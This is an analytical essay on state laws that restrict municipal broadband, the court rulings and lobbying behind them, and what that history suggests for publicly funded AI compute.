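# State Preemption of Public Broadband and the Political Prospects of Public AI Compute

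## Public broadband, state preemption and public AI compute explained

A municipal network is a broadband network owned by a city, county or public utility. Several hundred operate in the United States. Some sell internet service directly to households, in competition with cable and telephone companies, and others lease their capacity to private providers. Since the late 1990s, many states have passed laws that restrict or forbid these networks, usually with the support of the companies that would have to compete with them. More recently, governments have begun to pay for, and in some cases own, the computers used to develop and run artificial intelligence. As with broadband, a few private firms already sell this service, so the history of public broadband offers some guide to how these public projects may fare.

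### Municipal networks

Schwartzbach's *Should States Fund Municipal Broadband and Cooperatives?* dates the first municipal network to 1989, when Glasgow, Kentucky, began offering home internet service. Most later networks are small. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which advocates for municipal networks, counted more than 400 of them serving over 700 communities, with an average population of 16,000, in *Interactive Map Shows Rise in Municipal Broadband Networks, Unveils Nationwide Trends* (2024). About fifteen new networks a year had opened over the previous decade, up from six a year between 2001 and 2008. The institute found seven that opened in 2025, which it describes in *Meet the Municipal Networks that Launched in 2025*.

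Many of these networks grew out of city-owned electric companies. Ford's older study, *Does Municipal Supply of Communications Crowd-Out Private Communications Investment?*, counted 2,007 municipalities that supplied electricity, of which over 600 also provided some kind of communications service. A city with its own electric utility already has poles, line crews and a billing relationship with every household, so it can add fibre more easily than a city starting from nothing. The usual motives, according to the institute's *Community Network Map*, are economic development, better access to education and health care, and steadier prices. Rural places often build networks because no private company offers a fast connection.

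Critics answer that cities lack the expertise to run a commercial network, that taxpayers bear the loss when one fails, and that public entry causes "crowding out", meaning private firms invest less than they otherwise would.

### Why broadband has few sellers

The cost of building wired networks explains much of the dispute over public broadband. Most of the cost comes before the first customer pays anything, and most of it is sunk, meaning the owner cannot recover it by selling or moving the asset if the business fails. The Fiber Broadband Association (2026), a trade group, put the median cost of laying fibre in 2025 at $18 a foot underground, or about $59,000 a kilometre, and $8 a foot on poles. Labour, which cannot be resold, made up 72 per cent of the underground cost. Zou (2025), in *Dynamic Competition in Networked Markets*, inferred a similar cost of $56,000 a kilometre from where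 companies chose to expand around Boston between 2015 and 2019.

Once the line is in place, serving one more household on it costs little. If a kilometre of street has fifty homes, one network can spread the line's $59,000 cost over fifty customers, or $1,180 each. If a second company lays its own line and wins half the homes, each firm must recover $2,360 per customer, and residents pay for two lines when one could serve them all.

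The US Department of Justice explained in a 2008 report why a second broadband company usually stays out of a market. When companies sell identical products, price competition pushes the price towards the cost of supplying one more unit, which for broadband is close to nothing. The incumbent has already paid for construction, so it does better to accept a low price than to leave. The newcomer can foresee a price war that would leave it nothing with which to repay the cost of building, so it does not build. Simon Wilkie, an economist who spoke at the department's symposium, called this the "dumb pipe paradox".

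The trap has loosened over time. A single line now carries telephone, television and internet, so it earns more, and Wilkie told the department that the investment needed for a wired connection to a home had fallen from about $2,900 to as little as $700. Firms can also compete on speed instead of price. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Pleased With Pace of Broadband Deployments* (2026) reported that the Federal Communications Commission, the national telecoms regulator, found in August 2026 that 76.9 per cent of people had at least two ground-based providers offering 100 megabits per second down and 20 up. In its own summary the FCC (2026) put the share with three or more at 43.4 per cent, or 77 per cent counting satellite, although subscribers to Starlink, the main satellite service, reach those speeds less than half the time. Most Americans therefore have two or three ground-based providers to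 choose from at these speeds, and nearly a quarter have one at most.

A city can build a broadband network where a private firm would not, because it can accept a slower payback and count benefits that don't produce subscriber revenue, such as new employers or connected schools. It typically issues municipal bonds and plans to repay them from the network's revenue. Policy writers call such a network a public option, meaning a publicly owned service that people can choose to use while private services remain available. Incumbents see it as a rival that does not have to make a profit.

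### What a city may do

A city's power to build a broadband network depends on its state. The US Constitution divides power between the federal government and the states and does not mention cities. In *Hunter v. City of Pittsburgh* (1907), the Supreme Court held that a state may change or withdraw a city's powers "at its pleasure".

State courts had already built a doctrine on this basis, known as Dillon's rule. John F. Dillon, the chief justice of Iowa, set it out in 1868 and in a later treatise, partly because he worried about corrupt and wasteful city governments. *Home Rule Reinforcement* (2026), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, breaks the rule into an assumption and two principles. The assumption is that cities owe their existence and all their powers to the state legislature. The first principle is that a city therefore has only the powers that the legislature expressly grants,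 those that such a grant necessarily implies, and those indispensable to the city's purposes. The second is that if it is unclear whether a city has a power, the court rules against the city. Under a strict version of the rule, a city that wants to sell broadband has to find a statute that allows it, and an old law about "public utilities" may be too vague.

Reformers responded with home rule, a provision, usually in the state constitution, that gives cities a general power to govern themselves. Missouri adopted the first in 1875. The early version gave cities authority over "municipal affairs" and some protection from state interference in them, but courts decided what counted as municipal and often read the phrase narrowly. In 1953 the American Municipal Association proposed the version that most home rule states now follow, in which a city may do almost anything the legislature could authorise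 until the legislature forbids it. This gave cities more freedom to start things but removed the protection for what they had started. Under Ohio's 1912 amendment, for example, cities write their own charters and run their own affairs, but the state can still override them on matters such as the minimum wage, according to the textbook chapter *Intergovernmental Relationships*.

State preemption occurs when a state law removes or limits a power local governments would otherwise have. It may be implied, when a court finds that a local rule conflicts with state law, or express, when the statute names the local power and takes it away. Home rule rarely stops express preemption. Seventeen states have added constitutional clauses that protect local powers, mostly by requiring courts to interpret those powers broadly, but *Home Rule Reinforcement* points out that these clauses are a poor defence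 against a statute that leaves nothing to interpret. Broadband preemption is sometimes a flat ban, but more often it sets conditions on price, finance or procedure. *The State of State Preemption* (Gonsalves, 2024) counted sixteen states with such laws.

Economists use "preemption" to mean private firms building early to discourage a city from entering the market, as Wilson (2025) does in *Does Public Competition Crowd Out*. A clearer name for that is preemptive investment. From here on, "preemption" means the act of a state legislature.

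### AI compute and its public forms

Compute, short for computational power, covers the chips that do the calculating, the software that drives them, and the buildings, cables and cooling around them. AI uses it at two stages. Training sets a model's internal numbers by passing a very large amount of data through it, often on thousands of chips at once. Inference runs the finished model to answer a request, which takes far less compute each time but happens with every use. Most of this work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed for video games. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, cites an estimate that GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, took thousands of GPU-years to train and cost millions of dollars. Models have grown much larger since, and universities and small companies have had trouble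 getting even modest amounts of computing time.

Governments have responded with programmes that serve different groups. The most common type is a computing cluster for researchers, who apply for time on it. The European High-Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) pools money from the EU and its member states to build supercomputers, and reserves half their capacity for researchers based in the EU. A 2024 amendment extended its work to "AI Factories", which use that capacity for AI training, according to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The United States has the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), and in 2025 California ordered a plan for a public cluster called CalCompute. Davies and Vipra's interviewees told them that most of the researchers and start-ups who want this help need a small group of GPUs and some technical support, and that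 few need a record-breaking machine.

Government agencies have different computing needs. An agency usually has a specific task and restrictions on where its data can go, so security and control over the data matter more to it than scale.

An AI service open to the public would most resemble a municipal network that sells to households. Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Regulation*, imagined a "public option" for language models, similar to public banking, and a set of library-like organisations where anyone could use a range of models and get help with them. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) adds that publishing a model's code and weights is not enough, because someone has to pay to host and run the model. That cost grows with use. An extra household on a fibre line costs the owner little, but every answer from a model takes electricity and chip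 time. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) stresses these demands in arguing that a public AI utility would need budgets and priority rules like those of an electricity grid. A popular AI service could therefore strain its funding in a way that a popular broadband network does not.

The most expensive form is training frontier-scale models, which are meant to be close to the best that private companies have. The public body then competes on quality with firms that replace their products every few months. Vincent and colleagues say that perhaps the biggest risk of public AI is that people will ignore it if it isn't competitive with private options. They add that a weaker system could still teach officials how AI works and give scientists something to study. Training or hosting models is public model provision, a larger commitment than public AI compute, which can be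 limited to supplying the machines.

These programmes also differ in who owns the hardware. A government can buy and run its own machines, or it can buy time from private cloud companies and pass it on to users, for instance as vouchers, as India's national AI programme does. Many programmes mix the two. The NAIRR pilot combined $30 million of federal money with $80 million in private contributions. Buying cloud time is quicker to arrange and easier to change, but Davies and Vipra warn that it may simply subsidise incumbents. A government that owns its cluster still depends on a few chip makers. The choice should also affect the politics. A city fibre network takes customers from the cable company, but cloud vouchers bring the cloud company new ones, so it has little reason to lobby against them.

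### What survival means, and what broadband can show

The question is which political coalitions and legal structures have let public options survive alongside private sellers, and how far the answer applies to AI. "Survive" can mean that no law bans the service, that its funding continues, or that it is still publicly owned and running ten years after it opened.

These do not always occur together. No law blocked the exascale supercomputer that the British government planned at a cost of around £900 million, but the government paused the funding. Provo, Utah, built a $39 million fibre network in 2004, ran it lawfully, and sold it to Google in 2013 for one dollar. Chattanooga's city-owned electric utility has sold gigabit service across its whole territory since 2010, in a state that allows municipal broadband only where a city already owns its electric company. In North Carolina, Gonsalves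 reports, no new municipal network has appeared since a restrictive law took effect, yet the one in Wilson still thrives. Because a law can block new networks and leave an established one alone, the survival of one network is weak evidence that other cities can still build their own. Public AI also cannot yet be judged by the ten-year test, since EuroHPC dates only from 2018 and the programmes designed for AI from the start are younger.

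The history of broadband is evidence about AI where the same cause operates in both. If cable companies fought city networks because those networks would take their customers, then cloud and AI companies should resist a public chatbot far more than a research cluster. Other lessons may not apply to AI. A failed public cluster is easier to reuse than a failed fibre network, because GPUs can be reassigned to other users while a fibre line serves one house. Preemption also requires a legislature with authority over the public owner. A state can take a power away from a city, but not from a national programme, and it does not need to preempt its own cluster because it can stop funding it.

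The evidence on broadband comes from statutes, court rulings, lobbying and ballot records, histories of particular networks, and econometric studies that estimate how city networks and the bans on them affected investment and prices. Two older cases help to check this evidence. Publicly owned electricity has a much longer record of conflict between public and private sellers, and public research computing is closer to most of what governments now do for AI. The direct record on public AI compute, up to late 2026, is the shortest.

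## What state laws forbid and what the courts have allowed

Most preemption laws set conditions on municipal broadband, and these can be so strict that no city meets them. Cities have challenged the laws under federal law and lost the major cases.

### Bans, caps and boundaries

Nebraska comes closest to a complete ban. FindLaw's *Nebraska Revised Statutes Chapter 86. Telecommunications and Technology § 86-594* provides that a public body other than a power supplier "shall not provide on a retail or wholesale basis any broadband services". This stops a city from selling to households and from building lines to lease to private companies. The ban exempts services that a public body was lawfully providing before 2005. A neighbouring section, in Justia's *Retail or wholesale service; how construed* (2023), also lets public bodies run networks for their own internal use. According to Gonsalves,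 other Nebraska rules make it nearly impossible for a city to lease out dark fibre, which is cable that the city lays but does not operate. The city of Lincoln works around these rules by leasing out empty underground pipe, through which private companies pull their own cable.

Nevada bars cities of 25,000 people or more, and counties of 55,000 or more, from providing telecommunications services. The smaller cities and counties that may still provide them have fewer customers to share the cost of construction.

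Tennessee, Alabama and North Carolina limit the area a network may serve. A 1999 Tennessee law lets a city that runs an electric plant sell internet service, but only "within its service area". It gives no such authority to cities without an electric utility. Alabama confines a network to its community's boundaries, which has kept Opelika from serving its neighbours. North Carolina restricts a city to its "corporate limits".

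Such a boundary also weakens the network inside it, because fewer customers share its fixed costs. North Carolina's Local Government Commission, which oversees city borrowing, warned legislators that the proposed boundaries would "weaken the financial viability" of two existing city systems. The FCC quoted that warning in its ruling on the law, *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2015).

Gonsalves writes that Utah law in effect lets a city build a network and lease it to private providers but not sell to households itself, so most of the state's municipal networks are open-access wholesale networks. Spanish Fork still sells directly because its network is older than the law. In 2013 the state also restricted the bonds that cities can issue for telecommunications, which are the usual way to pay for construction. Virginia lets municipal electric utilities sell broadband but not cable television.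 That was a serious handicap when most cable companies competed on bundles. The FCC cited an estimate that 43.4 per cent of cable subscribers in 2013 bought television, internet and telephone service together.

### Private companies first

Pennsylvania gives the local telephone company a right of first refusal. A city that wants to sell broadband must first ask the company in writing to provide the service. The city may go ahead only if the company "has not agreed to provide the data speeds requested" within two months. If the company agrees, it has fourteen months from the date of the request to deliver. The test covers only speed, so the city can't object that the service will be expensive or unreliable.

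Montana allows a public provider only where the service is "not otherwise available from a private internet services provider". Gonsalves points out that a company can make service count as available by serving a few addresses at a very high price. In Michigan, a city must invite bids and may build its own network only if it receives fewer than three qualified bids from private companies.

North Carolina's 2011 law, *Provision of Communications Service by Cities*, combines this approach with several others. Before it builds, a city must seek proposals from private firms and try to negotiate a contract with the best candidate, and then with the second best. It must hold two public hearings at least thirty days apart and publish its feasibility study and business plan beforehand, where competitors can read them. A city may not borrow to build "without first holding a special election", which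 it may hold only alongside a scheduled election. The FCC estimated that this process could take about 27 months. Louisiana also requires a referendum.

Supporters can defend most of these steps individually. Residents who will bear the loss if a network fails have a good claim to a vote and a hearing. The FCC objected to the steps' combined weight and to the absence of any equivalent for private companies, reasoning that "a thicket may constitute a barrier." It gave the example of a statute with 100 requirements that each cost $1,000 to meet. No single requirement would deter anyone, but together they would add $100,000 to the costs of only one competitor.

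### Imputed costs and the four-year test

Imputed costs are costs that a public provider does not bear but must by law add to its prices. North Carolina forbids a city to price any communications service "below the cost of providing the service". That cost must include capital at the rate a private company would pay for it, and all the taxes and fees a private company would owe. Louisiana, South Carolina and Wisconsin have similar rules.

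An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose a city borrows $20 million at 4 per cent over twenty years to build a network that will eventually have 4,000 customers. It repays $1.47 million a year and spends another $1.6 million on staff, repairs and its connection to the wider internet. The total of $3.07 million comes to $64 per customer per month. The local cable company charges $80, and the city plans to charge $75.

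The city must then impute the costs a private company would face. If a private company would pay 10 per cent for capital, the same $20 million costs $2.35 million a year on paper, which adds $18.30 to each monthly bill. If it would owe $300,000 a year in taxes, that adds another $6.25. The lowest lawful price becomes about $88.50, so a network that could have charged $5 less than the cable company must charge $8.50 more. Fewer people will then sign up, which raises the cost per customer. With 3,000 customers and the same costs, the lowest lawful price rises to $118. In the first year, with perhaps 1,000 customers, it would be $354. The North Carolina clause lets a city spread the cost of its equipment over the equipment's useful life, but does not specify how many customers to divide by. Gonsalves expects such gaps to lead to endless litigation.

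The tax part of the calculation is less fictional than critics suggest. North Carolina requires the city to pay an equivalent of those taxes to its own general fund, the county and the state, so the network's real cost in the example is about $70. The city never pays the remaining $18.30, and if customers did pay $88.50, it would keep the difference as a surplus. The rule on capital therefore works as a price floor. A network with no competitor could meet it by charging its customers more, but a network with a competitor may have no lawful price at which it can win customers.

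The case for imputation is that a city borrows cheaply because taxpayers stand behind it and its bonds often carry tax advantages, not because it is better at running a network. Without an adjustment, a wasteful public network could undercut an efficient private one. The FCC replied that private firms can offer introductory discounts and cover losses in one business with profits from another, while North Carolina's law bars cities from doing either. It also noted that existing imputation rules in federal communications law are mostly meant to stop companies with substantial market power from squeezing rivals that depend on them. North Carolina applies its rule to a newcomer with no market power. The FCC has the better argument here. Payments in place of taxes are enough to remove the tax advantage, and no private company has to recover its full cost of capital on every service it sells.

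Florida requires a city to produce a plan under which revenue exceeds operating expenses and debt payments "within four years". The table applies this test to the same invented network at its planned price of $75, with costs of $3.07 million every year.

| Year | Customers | Revenue ($ million) | Surplus or loss ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.90 | −2.17 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1.80 | −1.27 |
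| 3 | 2,700 | 2.43 | −0.64 |
| 4 | 3,200 | 2.88 | −0.19 |
| 5 | 3,600 | 3.24 | +0.17 |
| 6 to 20 | 4,000 | 3.60 | +0.53 a year |

The network fails the Florida test by $190,000 in its fourth year, so a lawyer applying the test could not approve it. It passes in its fifth year, and over twenty years it repays its loan and recovers its early losses with interest. A city council looking at the whole period could reasonably approve it.

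The example also shows how restrictions from different states would combine. The network loses $4.3 million in its first four years, and someone has to cover that loss. Alabama forbids a city to use local taxes or other funds for start-up expenses. North Carolina forbids any subsidy from another city service, without defining the term. The FCC illustrated the difficulty of identifying a subsidy with a pole that carries both electric and broadband lines. Suppose the two services share $100 of costs, broadband adds $10 of its own and electricity adds $30. Broadband earns $40 and electricity $100. Total revenue equals total cost, and each service earns more than it adds in costs. But if an accountant splits the shared $100 equally, broadband appears to cost $60 and to receive a $20 subsidy, and a competitor could sue on that basis.

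A state can permit public broadband but set conditions that prevent it. North Carolina's law exempts cities that serve "unserved" areas, but it defines an unserved area as a census block where at least half of households have no internet service that meets a minimum speed, or have it only by satellite. The FCC traced that minimum to its own 2008 category of 768 kilobits per second. By 2015 the FCC's benchmark for download speed was 25 megabits, more than thirty times as fast. A city must also prove that each block qualifies, and the city of Wilson told the FCC that it could gather the data only by polling households one at a time.

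### Why the counts differ

The number of restrictive states depends on what counts as a restriction. In 2019 the Institute for Local Self-Reliance counted nineteen, following the law firm Baller Stokes & Lide, while BroadbandNow, a website that compares internet providers, listed twenty-five in *Defining Municipal Broadband Roadblocks* (2019). BroadbandNow included Colorado, where a city needed a majority vote to build a network. The law firm had dropped Colorado because it considered the vote a "mere annoyance". BroadbandNow also included Connecticut, whose utility regulator had ruled that towns couldn't use their reserved space on utility poles to sell broadband, and two states that denied some state grants to municipal networks in places with private service.

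The gap has since narrowed. BroadbandNow's later list has seventeen states with restrictive laws and four with lesser obstacles, according to Telecompetitor's *Will BEAD Rules Drive States to Rethink Anti-Municipal Broadband Laws?* (BEAD is a federal broadband grant programme). Minnesota rolled back its law in May 2024, and removing it from the seventeen leaves the same sixteen states that Gonsalves lists. Colorado repealed its vote requirement in 2023 and should likewise come off the list of four, leaving Iowa, Oregon and Wyoming.

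People who count these laws also disagree about what individual laws mean. BroadbandNow lists Missouri as barring municipal broadband outright, but Gonsalves reads the same law as exempting "Internet-type" services, and points to North Kansas City, whose municipal network gives every resident free fibre service.

The count of sixteen dates from October 2024, before the 2025 and 2026 legislative sessions, so it is only a good estimate for late 2026. Nebraska's ban, the strictest law on the list, is still current law according to Counsel Stack's *Agency or political subdivision of state; limitation on power* (2026). But the list can change. Around 2004, when the Supreme Court was considering its first case on these laws, Light Reading reported that Arkansas prohibited municipal telephone service and that Minnesota required a 65 per cent vote. Both states have since loosened their rules.

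### *Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League*

Cities that lost authority under these laws turned to the federal government. Federal law can override state law, which is also called preemption. Section 253 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996 seemed to offer such an override, because it bars any state or local law that prohibits "the ability of any entity" to provide telecommunications services. In 1997 Missouri forbade its cities to sell such services. The next year a group of cities and their utilities asked the FCC to declare the ban invalid, arguing that a city is an "entity" under section 253.

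The FCC refused, although it criticised Missouri's policy. A federal appeals court sided with the cities, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision by eight votes to one in *Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League* (2004). Justice David Souter, who wrote the main opinion, gave two reasons.

Souter first argued that a federal override would not work properly on a government. When federal law strikes down a state's limits on cigarette advertising, the cigarette company can advertise because it already has the legal power and the money. A city gets both from its state, so if the state never authorised it to sell telephone service, striking down a ban would not let it do so. As Souter put it, "Freedom is not authority". Cities in states with broad home rule would gain a real choice while cities in neighbouring states would gain nothing, a result he called a "crazy quilt".

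The cities' reading had another odd result. Once a state had let its cities into the business, it could never withdraw permission, since the repeal would itself be a law that prohibits an entity from providing service. Souter called this a "one-way ratchet". The cities answered that section 253 allows laws that are "competitively neutral", so a state could still withdraw permission in a neutral way. Souter doubted that any withdrawal would be neutral, because he expected it to follow from "intense lobbying" by companies that wanted less competition. The Court thus ruled against the cities while accepting much of their account of why these laws exist.

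His second reason would have been enough on its own. In *Gregory v. Ashcroft* (1991), the Court had required Congress to speak very clearly before a federal law could interfere with how a state organises its government. Cities are part of that organisation, for the reason given in *Hunter v. City of Pittsburgh*, and "any entity" was not clear enough because it might mean only private entities. Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, would have decided the case on this ground alone, because he did not think avoiding bad consequences was a good enough reason to choose one reading of a text.

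Justice John Paul Stevens dissented. Both sides agreed that Congress meant section 253 to protect electric utilities that entered the telephone business. The country then had more than 2,000 publicly owned electric utilities and about 230 owned by investors, so Stevens found it implausible that Congress had forgotten the public ones. A Senate committee had heard from the manager of the electric utility in Glasgow, Kentucky, the town with the first municipal network. Stevens also thought the Court could avoid the strange results. Under his reading, a state would not have to give a city any power or money, but it could not single out telecommunications when it took an existing power away. The majority replied that section 253 also covers laws that merely have "the effect" of prohibiting entry, so the text gave no basis for treating targeted and general repeals differently.

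Stevens's account of what Congress knew is persuasive, but a state could easily have avoided his rule by replacing a general grant of power to its cities with a list of permitted services that omitted broadband.

### The FCC order and *Tennessee v. FCC*

*Nixon* concerned a flat ban. Ten years later, in July 2014, Chattanooga's electric utility and the city of Wilson, North Carolina, asked the FCC to override their states' limits on municipal broadband. They argued that *Nixon* did not cover states that let cities sell broadband but restrict how they do it. Both already sold gigabit service and had requests for it from neighbouring communities. The utility asked the FCC to strike only the phrase "within its service area" from Tennessee's law, while Wilson asked it to strike all of North Carolina's 2011 law.

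In February 2015 the FCC agreed, by three votes to two, and overrode the four words in Tennessee's law and most of North Carolina's. It relied on section 706 of the 1996 act, which requires it to encourage the spread of broadband by "removing barriers to infrastructure investment" and promoting competition. The FCC reasoned that a state is organising its own government when it withholds the power to sell broadband, but is making communications policy when it grants that power and then sets prices, territories and procedures. It considered such policy a federal matter because the internet crosses state lines, and concluded that the clear-statement requirement did not apply. It found support in the official title of North Carolina's law, which describes the law's method as "Regulating Local Government Competition with Private Business".

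Both states sued, and in August 2016 the Sixth Circuit reversed the order in *State of TN v. FCC, et al* (2016). Judge John Rogers reasoned that because no federal rule required Chattanooga or Wilson to expand or to charge any particular price, the FCC's order only decided whether the state or the city would make those choices. *Nixon* required a clear statement from Congress for that kind of interference. Section 706 never mentions public providers, and its instruction to remove barriers is even vaguer than the phrase "any entity" in section 253, which was already too vague to meet that standard.

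Rogers also rejected the FCC's distinction between bans and conditions. If the FCC were right, a state could forbid municipal broadband completely but could not allow it with limits, and he thought that result at least as strange as the ones in *Nixon*. Chattanooga's home rule status did not help the FCC, because no one had claimed that the Tennessee law violated the state's constitution. The court accepted the benefits the FCC had described but treated them as irrelevant. Herbert Slatery, Tennessee's attorney general in 2016, also said the case "was not about access to broadband" but about federal power over the state.

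Judge Helene White agreed with the majority on most of the order but dissented on imputed costs. She wrote that territorial limits, hearings, elections and the ban on subsidies all concern how a state controls its cities, even if the state's real aim is to shape the broadband market. She called the pricing rule "exclusively regulatory and commercial", with little connection to the way a state governs. Had her view prevailed, the FCC could have struck down the $88.50 floor from the example above, but a city would still have needed to hold an election, stay inside its limits and fund its early losses without a subsidy. The difference would have been small for most cities, though a network that could meet the other conditions would have benefited.

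A general federal law favouring competition or infrastructure therefore does not shield a city from its state. The Sixth Circuit described its decision as limited and left open whether Congress could, if it spoke clearly enough, give the FCC the power to override these laws. Tennessee argued that the Constitution would forbid this even if Congress spoke clearly. The court also left open what would happen if a federal rule imposed a duty on providers and a state then forbade its cities to comply. Rogers gave the example of a federal rule requiring providers to serve at least fifty square miles in a state that limited municipal networks to twenty-five. That conflict would differ from Chattanooga's because the federal rule would have removed the choice altogether.

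The FCC did not try again to preempt these state laws. According to the law firm Kelley Drye's *Sixth Circuit Reverses FCC’s Preemption of State Laws on Municipal Broadband*, its chairman, Tom Wheeler, appeared to concede the point and offered to testify for state bills that would lift the restrictions. After 2016 the contest went back to the state legislatures.

### Money with conditions

Congress can also attach conditions to grants. Because a state can refuse the money, this avoids the problem of ordering it to reorganise its government. In 2021 Congress created the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, which provides $42.5 billion for new networks through the states. Gonsalves quotes the law as requiring each state to "ensure the participation of non-traditional broadband providers", including municipalities. President Biden had originally proposed giving public and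 non-profit networks priority.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the federal agency that runs BEAD, required each state to report whether it would waive its restrictions on municipal networks for BEAD applicants and, if not, how it would apply them. The rules listed imputed costs and limits on financing among these restrictions. They also appeared to let cities apply directly to the NTIA if a state refused to consider them. BroadbandNow predicted that states that kept these restrictions would almost certainly wait longer for their BEAD money.

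The condition turned out to be weak. Gonsalves reports that states that changed nothing still received their shares, and blames both Congress and the NTIA for not enforcing it. South Carolina's plan recorded residents' complaints about the lack of competition and noted that no public body had ever applied to have an area declared unserved, which state law required before it could sell internet service there. The plan added that the state's broadband office "may raise any concerns" with the legislature, but the law did not change. Disclosure carried no penalty for the states, and withholding billions of dollars would have punished the rural households the programme was meant to reach.

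By 2026 the NTIA was using grant conditions for a different purpose, to limit state regulation of broadband. Section 50 of its updated grant terms asks states to commit not to enforce laws that regulate broadband prices, impose net neutrality (the rule that a provider must treat all internet traffic alike) or require open access, "or other utility-style rules on broadband internet". Community Networks' *California Tells NTIA*, published in November 2026, describes California's response. On 2 November John Reynolds, the president of the state's utilities commission, accepted the state's $1.86 billion but denied that this obliged California to stop enforcing its laws. He argued that his commission could not waive its duties under state statutes or bind other state bodies. California's net neutrality law also makes any waiver of it void. The commission will sign contracts with grant recipients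 only after it settles the dispute with the NTIA.

Section 50, as quoted, concerns a state's regulation of internet providers and does not affect a city's right to own a network. But it shows that federal grant conditions can press states to loosen their rules for private providers, just as the 2021 condition pressed them to loosen their limits on public ones. Federal protection for cities through grants therefore depends on which administration writes the terms and whether it will withhold money when a state ignores them.

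### What the texts leave out

The statutes and rulings establish what a city may lawfully do, but these cases offer little evidence of what cities would have done without the restrictions. An association of local telecommunications officials told the FCC that at least five North Carolina communities had dropped fibre plans because of the 2011 law, and that the state had five community-owned systems in 2014, the same number as in 2011. Those claims came from supporters of municipal networks in a case they wanted to win. The lack of growth is also weak evidence of the law's effect. At the national rate of about fifteen new networks a year, a typical state would gain about one in three years, so a state could easily gain none even without such a law.

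Gonsalves still found no new network in North Carolina in 2024, thirteen years after the law passed, by which time an average state would have gained about four. The absence of new networks over this longer period is harder to attribute to chance, but cities in the state may have held back because of cost, improved private service, or the struggles they had seen other cities' networks face.

The strictness of a state's law also doesn't predict how many municipal networks the state has. Despite Tennessee's limits, Knoxville is now building what will be the country's largest municipal network. Florida lets cities offer broadband if they meet certain conditions, and Gonsalves thinks many cities there probably could have met them, but the rules scared them off.

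## Lobbying for the restrictions and the campaigns that repealed them

Cable and telephone companies lobbied for many of these laws, and their lobbying is best documented in North Carolina, where the legislature passed House Bill 129 in 2011 after rejecting similar bills for years. Opposition to the restrictions is better documented in Colorado, where a 2005 law let each community vote to exempt itself. More than 120 did so, and the legislature repealed the law in 2023 without opposition from the cable industry.

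### House Bill 129

According to The Daily Tar Heel (2011), Time Warner Cable, then North Carolina's largest cable operator, had pressed for a law of this kind since 2005. That year a state appeals court ruled for a city that ran its own fibre. In late 2006 the city of Wilson decided to build a network to every home. O'Boyle and Mitchell write in *The Empire Lobbies Back*, a report for two groups that support municipal networks, that Wilson had first tried and failed to get Time Warner Cable and the local telephone company to improve their service.

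The companies then worked for four years to pass a bill, according to *Broadband law to go into effect* by the Salisbury reporter Emily Ford (2011). Democrats controlled the legislature and voted the bills down, but in November 2010 Republicans won both chambers for the first time in more than a century. Representative Marilyn Avila, a Republican, filed House Bill 129 the following February, and it became law on 21 May 2011.

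The change of party control got the bill through, but Democrats helped. The North Carolina General Assembly's *House Roll Call Vote Transcript for Roll Call #438* (2011) records the final House vote as 84 to 32. All 65 Republicans who voted supported the bill, while Democrats split 19 to 32. Overriding a veto in North Carolina takes three-fifths of the votes, which would have been 70 of the 116 cast that day, so House Republicans could not have overridden one alone. Open States' *Level Playing Field/Local Gov't Competition* (2011) lists a Democrat, Carney, as a primary sponsor.

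The governor, Bev Perdue, also a Democrat, neither signed nor vetoed the bill. In Leslie's *Perdue, fans, foes on broadband bill decision*, she called herself "very unhappy with the concept" but cited the Umstead Act, a state law that bars government from competing with private business. She hoped the private companies would now build in the mountains and the rural northeast, and said the state should look at the law again if they did not.

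The sponsors also weakened the opposition by protecting the cities that already had networks. The UNC School of Government's *Level Playing Field/Local Gov't Competition* (2011) traces these protections through the bill's history. The first version exempted existing networks only from the rules on subsidies, prices and taxes. In March a House committee exempted them from most of the bill as long as they stayed inside set boundaries, and in April a Senate committee drew those boundaries for Wilson, Salisbury and the network Davidson and Mooresville ran together. *NC Senate gives nod to House Bill 129* (Ford, 2011) reported that Salisbury had argued it was unfair to change the rules after a city had borrowed millions, because the debt would become harder to repay. Once exempt, the cities with the most experience running networks had less reason to fight for cities that had not yet built one.

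### The campaign contributions

*Dialing Up the Dollars*, a 2012 report by Denise Roth Barber of the non-partisan National Institute on Money in State Politics, compared telecoms contributions with votes on the bill. According to Heaton's *Was North Carolina's Broadband Law Influenced by Money?*, the report's main finding was that six telecoms companies and two related associations gave about $1.6 million to state candidates between 2006 and 2011. *Payoff* (2012), from the campaigning blog Stop the Cap!, reproduced the report's averages for individual lawmakers.

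| Lawmakers | Average received | Compared with | Average received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voted for the bill | $3,768 | Voted against it | $2,135 |
| Four primary sponsors | $9,438 | Did not sponsor it | $3,658 |
| Legislative leaders | $13,531 | Other lawmakers | $2,753 |
| Republicans | $3,824 | Democrats | $2,803 |

Lawmakers who voted yes received 76 per cent more on average than those who voted no. Thom Tillis, who became speaker of the House in January 2011, received $37,000 in 2010 and 2011, more than any other lawmaker, although he had run unopposed. He had received $4,250 in 2006 and 2008 combined.

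These figures do not prove that the companies bought votes, because donors give to politicians who already agree with them and give most to those who run the legislature. Tillis's spokesman told Heaton that the speaker had opposed municipal broadband since before he first ran for the House, and that donors seek out legislators in top positions. Martin Nesbitt, the Senate's Democratic leader, received $8,250 after getting nothing from these donors in earlier elections, which fits the second explanation. Even Community Networks, which campaigned against the bill, wrote that the data did not suggest "quid pro quo corruption".

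The totals for each election year are also evidence against the idea that the companies simply bought the law. They gave $481,478 in 2006, $541,952 in 2008 and $483,600 in 2010. They gave the most in 2008, but another Democratic legislature and no law followed that election. House Bill 129 came after the 2010 election. The size of a company's contributions also doesn't show how hard it lobbied. AT&T gave the most, $520,438 over the period, but Catharine Rice, who led an association of local telecoms officials, said the bill's strongest lobbying support came from Time Warner Cable, CenturyLink and the state cable association, which gave only $500 in 2010.

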